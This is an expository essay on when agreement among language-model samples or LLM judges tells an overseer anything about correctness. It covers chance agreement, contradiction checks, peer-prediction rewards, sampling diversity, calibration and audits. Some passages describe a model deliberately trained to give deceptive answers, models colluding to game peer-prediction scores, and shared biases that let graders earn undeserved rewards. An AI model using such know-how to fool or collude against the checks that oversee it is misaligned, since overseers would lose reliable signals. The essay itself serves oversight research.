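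Prompts with no right answer show how much agreement a model produces when there is nothing to know. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. On an ordinary question, an overseer might have taken 78% agreement as evidence that the model knew the answer. However, the test doesn't show how much of the agreement on ordinary questions has the same cause, and a model that picked every number equally often could still repeat a factual error.

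Graders sometimes agree by chance. If two graders each pass 95% of the work at random, they will agree on 90.5% of it (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the graders agree on 92% of the work, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16. A high kappa would show that the graders respond to the same features of the work, but those features could be length or style.

An overseer can find some shared errors by checking whether models contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example "61 is smaller than 72" with "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, the overseer can tell that they share an error without doing any arithmetic. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4.

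After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers. It would catch almost none from models trained to answer opposite claims consistently, so a result of zero does not show that the models share few errors.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses logic more generally, to work out every set of results consistent with the judges' votes, including those with correlated errors. For example, if one judge passes 90 of 100 outputs and another passes 40, they disagree on at least 50. At least one judge is wrong each time, so they can't both be 80% accurate. But if they agree on all 100, the votes are consistent with both judges being right every time or wrong every time.

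Estimating the correlation between errors without an answer key requires further assumptions. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) assumes that a single common factor explains all the correlation between the judges' errors. According to the paper, this assumption can't be tested and will probably fail for judges with the same base model, prompt template or preference tuning. If the extra correlation occurs only within model families, comparing judges across at least two families can correct for it. The paper has no solution for errors shared by the whole panel.

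### When disagreement equals the error rate

An overseer can sometimes estimate the error rate directly from disagreement. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that if the combined votes of classifiers from repeated runs of the same randomised training procedure are calibrated, two of them disagree, on average, as often as a single classifier is wrong.

The proof is short for yes/no questions. Take the questions on which a share q of the classifiers answer "yes". Two classifiers chosen at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that "yes" is correct on a share q of these questions. A random classifier is wrong with probability 1 − q when "yes" is correct and q when "no" is correct, so its error rate is

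q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

If q is 0.8, disagreement and error are both 32%. The two are equal on average but can differ widely on a single question.

The same argument applies to two samples from a calibrated language model, but it fails once post-training has concentrated the model's wrong answers. In the earlier example, two samples from the concentrated policy disagree about 4% of the time, although the policy is wrong 31% of the time. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) explains that the calibration error limits how far disagreement and error can diverge. But to measure calibration, the overseer still needs known answers to at least some similar questions.

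Consistency can still help compare results when it doesn't give the error rate. In *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025), the ratio of consistent to inconsistent annotations correlated with accuracy at 0.93 for GPT-3.5, the strongest correlation among the models tested. The paper recommends the ratio as a rule of thumb for choosing between models. Even with a correlation that high, the error rate could be far above the disagreement rate, and GPT-3.5 is an old model.

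### Peer prediction

Economists have long studied how to reward honest reports that nobody can check. Their answer, peer prediction, scores each person's report by its relationship to other people's reports. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a version for settings such as online courses in which students grade one another. For each piece of work, a grader's reward is

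R = A − B.

A is 1 if the grader agrees with a second grader and 0 otherwise. B is the agreement to expect from their habits alone,

B = h₁h₂ + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the shares of other work that the two graders passed. If both pass everything, A and B are both 1 and they earn nothing. Now suppose half the work is good and each grader independently judges 90% of it correctly. They agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected from their habits, and earn 0.32 on average.

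Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest grading is an equilibrium, meaning that no grader gains by being the only one to depart from it. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays graders more. The proof assumes that graders who make no effort can only report at random.

Errors shared on particular questions break that assumption. Suppose both graders pass every long essay and fail every short one, regardless of quality, and half the essays are long. They always agree, B is 0.5, and they earn 0.5, which is more than the careful graders earn. The correction uses only each grader's overall pass rate, so it can't remove agreement that comes from a shared reaction to length. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed with their random strings that language models can have such reactions.

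Checking a few reports against the truth may work better. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compared peer prediction backed by trusted evaluations with a simpler scheme, which sometimes rewards graders for matching a trusted evaluation and otherwise pays them whatever they report. The simpler scheme gave stronger incentives for honesty and needed fewer trusted evaluations than a large class of peer-prediction methods.

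Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate "expert" model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert read earns

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

Peer prediction rewards an answer for making the other answers easier to predict, as an informative answer should. To test the method, researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Further training with peer-prediction scores recovered most of the loss, even with an expert of only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model recovered less. For about 37,000 questions, peer prediction took 20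 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for a model judge.

Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover models that deceive alone while others answer honestly, and leave collusion as an open problem. If all the models hold the same misconception, they would earn the same undeserved reward as colluding models, because an answer that states the misconception helps the expert predict the rest. Suppose the expert gives the shared answer a probability of 25% at first and 90% after reading it once. The score is ln(0.9/0.25), or 1.28, whether the answer is true or false.

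### Spreading the answers out again

If an audit shows that agreement has lost its value because wrong answers no longer scatter, raising the temperature often fails to restore it. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the top answer was more than a million times as likely as the next. Restoring a 70/30 split from there would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which would still leave the top answer about 1,100 times as likely as the next.

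In the tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, too, a higher temperature seldom changed the majority answer. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety, doesn't increase it, but that changing the prompt reliably does. If a model still favours its right answers more strongly than its wrong ones, a higher temperature can make the difference visible in fewer samples, but it can't recreate a difference that training has removed.

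Sampling from an earlier version of the model avoids some of the concentration. Jang and colleagues measured how far models' answers strayed from a requested distribution, as the share of probability that would have to move for the two to match. For OLMo-2, this share averaged 0.24 in the base version, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. For Qwen2.5, removing the weight changes made by tuning lowered it from 0.46 to 0.20, while increasing those changes by a quarter raised it to 0.52.

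These tasks had no correct answers, so they show only that base models give more varied samples. The calibration of base models on short answers is a stronger reason to expect agreement between their samples to be better evidence. An overseer could take the answer from the post-trained model and use the base model's samples to judge how far to trust it. But outsiders often can't obtain the base version of a commercial model, and base models are worse at following instructions.

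Developers can also undo part of the tuning. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts a block of layers from the pretrained network back into the post-trained one. On questions with many correct answers, this produced the most varied responses in all three model families tested, and most of the responses were still correct. The choice of layers mattered. An overseer would still have to check whether agreement became more informative.

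Preventing the concentration during training gives developers more control. The usual penalty in learning from preferences keeps the policy close to its starting point and preserves variety with a single weight. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) separates the two, with a weight α for variety and a weight β for closeness. The best policy is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α),

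which is the standard formula when α equals β. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 0.3 turned an even choice into 99.8% for one answer when both weights were 0.05. Raising α alone to 0.3 gives 73%.

Too much variety lowers output quality, and the paper got its best results from intermediate settings. Some concentration is useful because it filters out raters' mistakes. In the paper's preference data, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time. Even a well-chosen α only makes the spread of answers match people's preferences more closely, which helps an overseer if people tend to prefer correct answers.

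### Asking for the alternatives

A model that gives the same answer every time may still be able to list the alternatives and estimate their probabilities. In Jang and colleagues' five test tasks, GPT-4o's samples missed the requested distribution by 0.52 on average, but its written descriptions missed by only 0.03. The prompt stated the distribution, so the model could succeed mostly by copying it. In a harder test on public opinion surveys, the model's answers missed the real results by 0.46 when it played individual respondents. Asking it once for the percentages instead reduced the error to 0.22.

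These percentages describe other people's opinions, not how likely an answer is to be true. In a small comparison on 50 science questions, Ding found that gpt-4.1-mini's stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.21 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for agreement between its samples. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result gives an overseer no reason to trust stated probabilities without an audit.

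Asking for several answers can also lower their quality. On creative tasks in *Creative Priming* (2026), asking for responses with probabilities increased variety but cut a judge's score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. The probabilities may not be what increases variety, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well. Any model can produce ten different answers when asked for ten, so an overseer can't infer uncertainty from variety alone.

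Training can make the stated probabilities more reliable. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model give an answer and a confidence q, then rewards it with

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.40 on average if it claims certainty, but only 0.24 if it states 60%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse in these experiments, and this reward improved it.

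*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers at once. In one example, the model gave a patient with fever who was coughing up blood a 40% chance of tuberculosis, 30% of pneumonia and 30% of bronchitis. The method scored 0.77 for covering correct diagnoses, up from 0.65 when the model was trained to give a single answer and confidence, and it used about 63% fewer tokens than repeated sampling. But the first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, down from 55%. On programming tasks, accuracy improved too. Both methods need correct answers for training, so, like an audit, they run into difficulty when the overseer moves on to questions without an answer key.

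When votes depend on format, a remedy that takes less compute is to shuffle the options or reword the question for each sample. Votes caused by an option's position then spread across different answers. In the opinion surveys, Jang and colleagues cut the error of simulated respondents by 21% this way, without extra compute.

### Evidence from elsewhere

New voting rules do little to correct errors that all the voters share. They barely helped Kohli's panel, even with weights set using the correct answers. A second model may add evidence if it errs on different questions. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%.

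One method has a second model read the first model's answer, then trains a classifier on both models' activations to detect repeated errors. When the classifier was trained on one set of questions and tested on another, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than that of a classifier using only the first model's activations. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested on the type of questions used in training, the AUROC was 0.825 without a second model, 0.845 with a small Llama, 0.869 with a large Qwen and 0.879 with a large Llama. In this comparison, the second model's size mattered more than its family. The method requires access to both models' activations and a set of labelled answers.

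Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a method that needs no labels. The overseer runs the answer through a second model once and measures how improbable the text is under that model. This can expose an error that the first model makes with confidence, but not if the second model makes the same error, because it then won't assign the text a low probability.

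Even a different type of judge can repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which grade work against a rubric more cheaply and quickly. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when instructed to avoid its suspected weaknesses. The results don't establish whether the cause was training, overly literal reading or unstated conventions in the human grades.

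Giving judges different information addresses the weakness of Dietrich and List's jury, whose members all see the same evidence. In the earlier example, sharing evidence capped the jury's confidence at 90%. If a second jury studies separate evidence that is equally reliable and misleads independently of the first jury's evidence, agreement between the two juries justifies 98.8% confidence. For instance, one judge might check a company's invoices while another checks its bank records. Simply dividing one file between judges could make them less competent, even though more independent, because each might lack the context needed to judge.

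Running a program, checking a proof or making a measurement gives the overseer evidence that doesn't come from a model's opinion. Such a check can reject a unanimous wrong answer, but it can select a right one only if some sample contains it. On MATH problems where the most common answer was wrong, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that a single answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong responses, depending on the model, so a verifier would have had few different candidates to choose from. Checks can also miss errors. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a valid proof may establish a slightly different statement from the one the overseer had in mind.

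### From questions people can answer to questions they can't

An audit requires known answers, but overseers most want to rely on agreement where they have none. The likelihood ratio and the model's overall accuracy can both differ between the audited questions and the others. Even if the ratio stays at 4, agreement raises confidence to about 90% when the model is right on 70% of questions, but only to 50% when it is right on 20%. Without an answer key, the overseer doesn't know which case applies.

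One reason to expect the ratio to fall is that training on checkable problems rewards right answers, while training on other questions may reward whatever people prefer or reward models score highly. Agreement could then remain informative on the audit problems but become uninformative elsewhere. The answer key may also contain misconceptions that the models share, and the audit would count those unanimous errors as successes.

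Methods for detecting shared errors lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on the datasets it was trained on but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones, although people could answer the questions in all the datasets.

An overseer can test how well an audit carries over to harder questions by hiding some of the known answers. The overseer computes the ratio on easier questions, uses it to predict how often unanimous answers will be wrong on harder ones, and then checks the prediction against the hidden answers. If the ratio is 12 on first-year university problems, 7 on final-year problems and 3 on problems that take experts weeks, assuming it is 12 on open research questions would be reckless. That assumption would be more credible if the ratio stayed near 12 throughout, particularly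 if the errors at each level had similar causes.

Questions whose answers arrive later, such as forecasts and the results of planned experiments, are useful because nobody can know the answers when the model responds. They test agreement under conditions closer to real use, provided that they resemble the questions the overseer cares about and the model hasn't changed in the meantime.

An overseer can test agreement most directly by checking a random sample of answers from actual use, even if each check takes a lot of work. If the overseer randomly selects 60 unanimous answers and all of them prove to be right, the error rate among unanimous answers is below 5% with 95% confidence. This holds however correlated the model's samples are, because the overseer has measured the errors instead of inferring them from votes. The selection has to include the hard cases, because if the overseer drops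 the answers that nobody can check, the 5% limit applies only to the rest.
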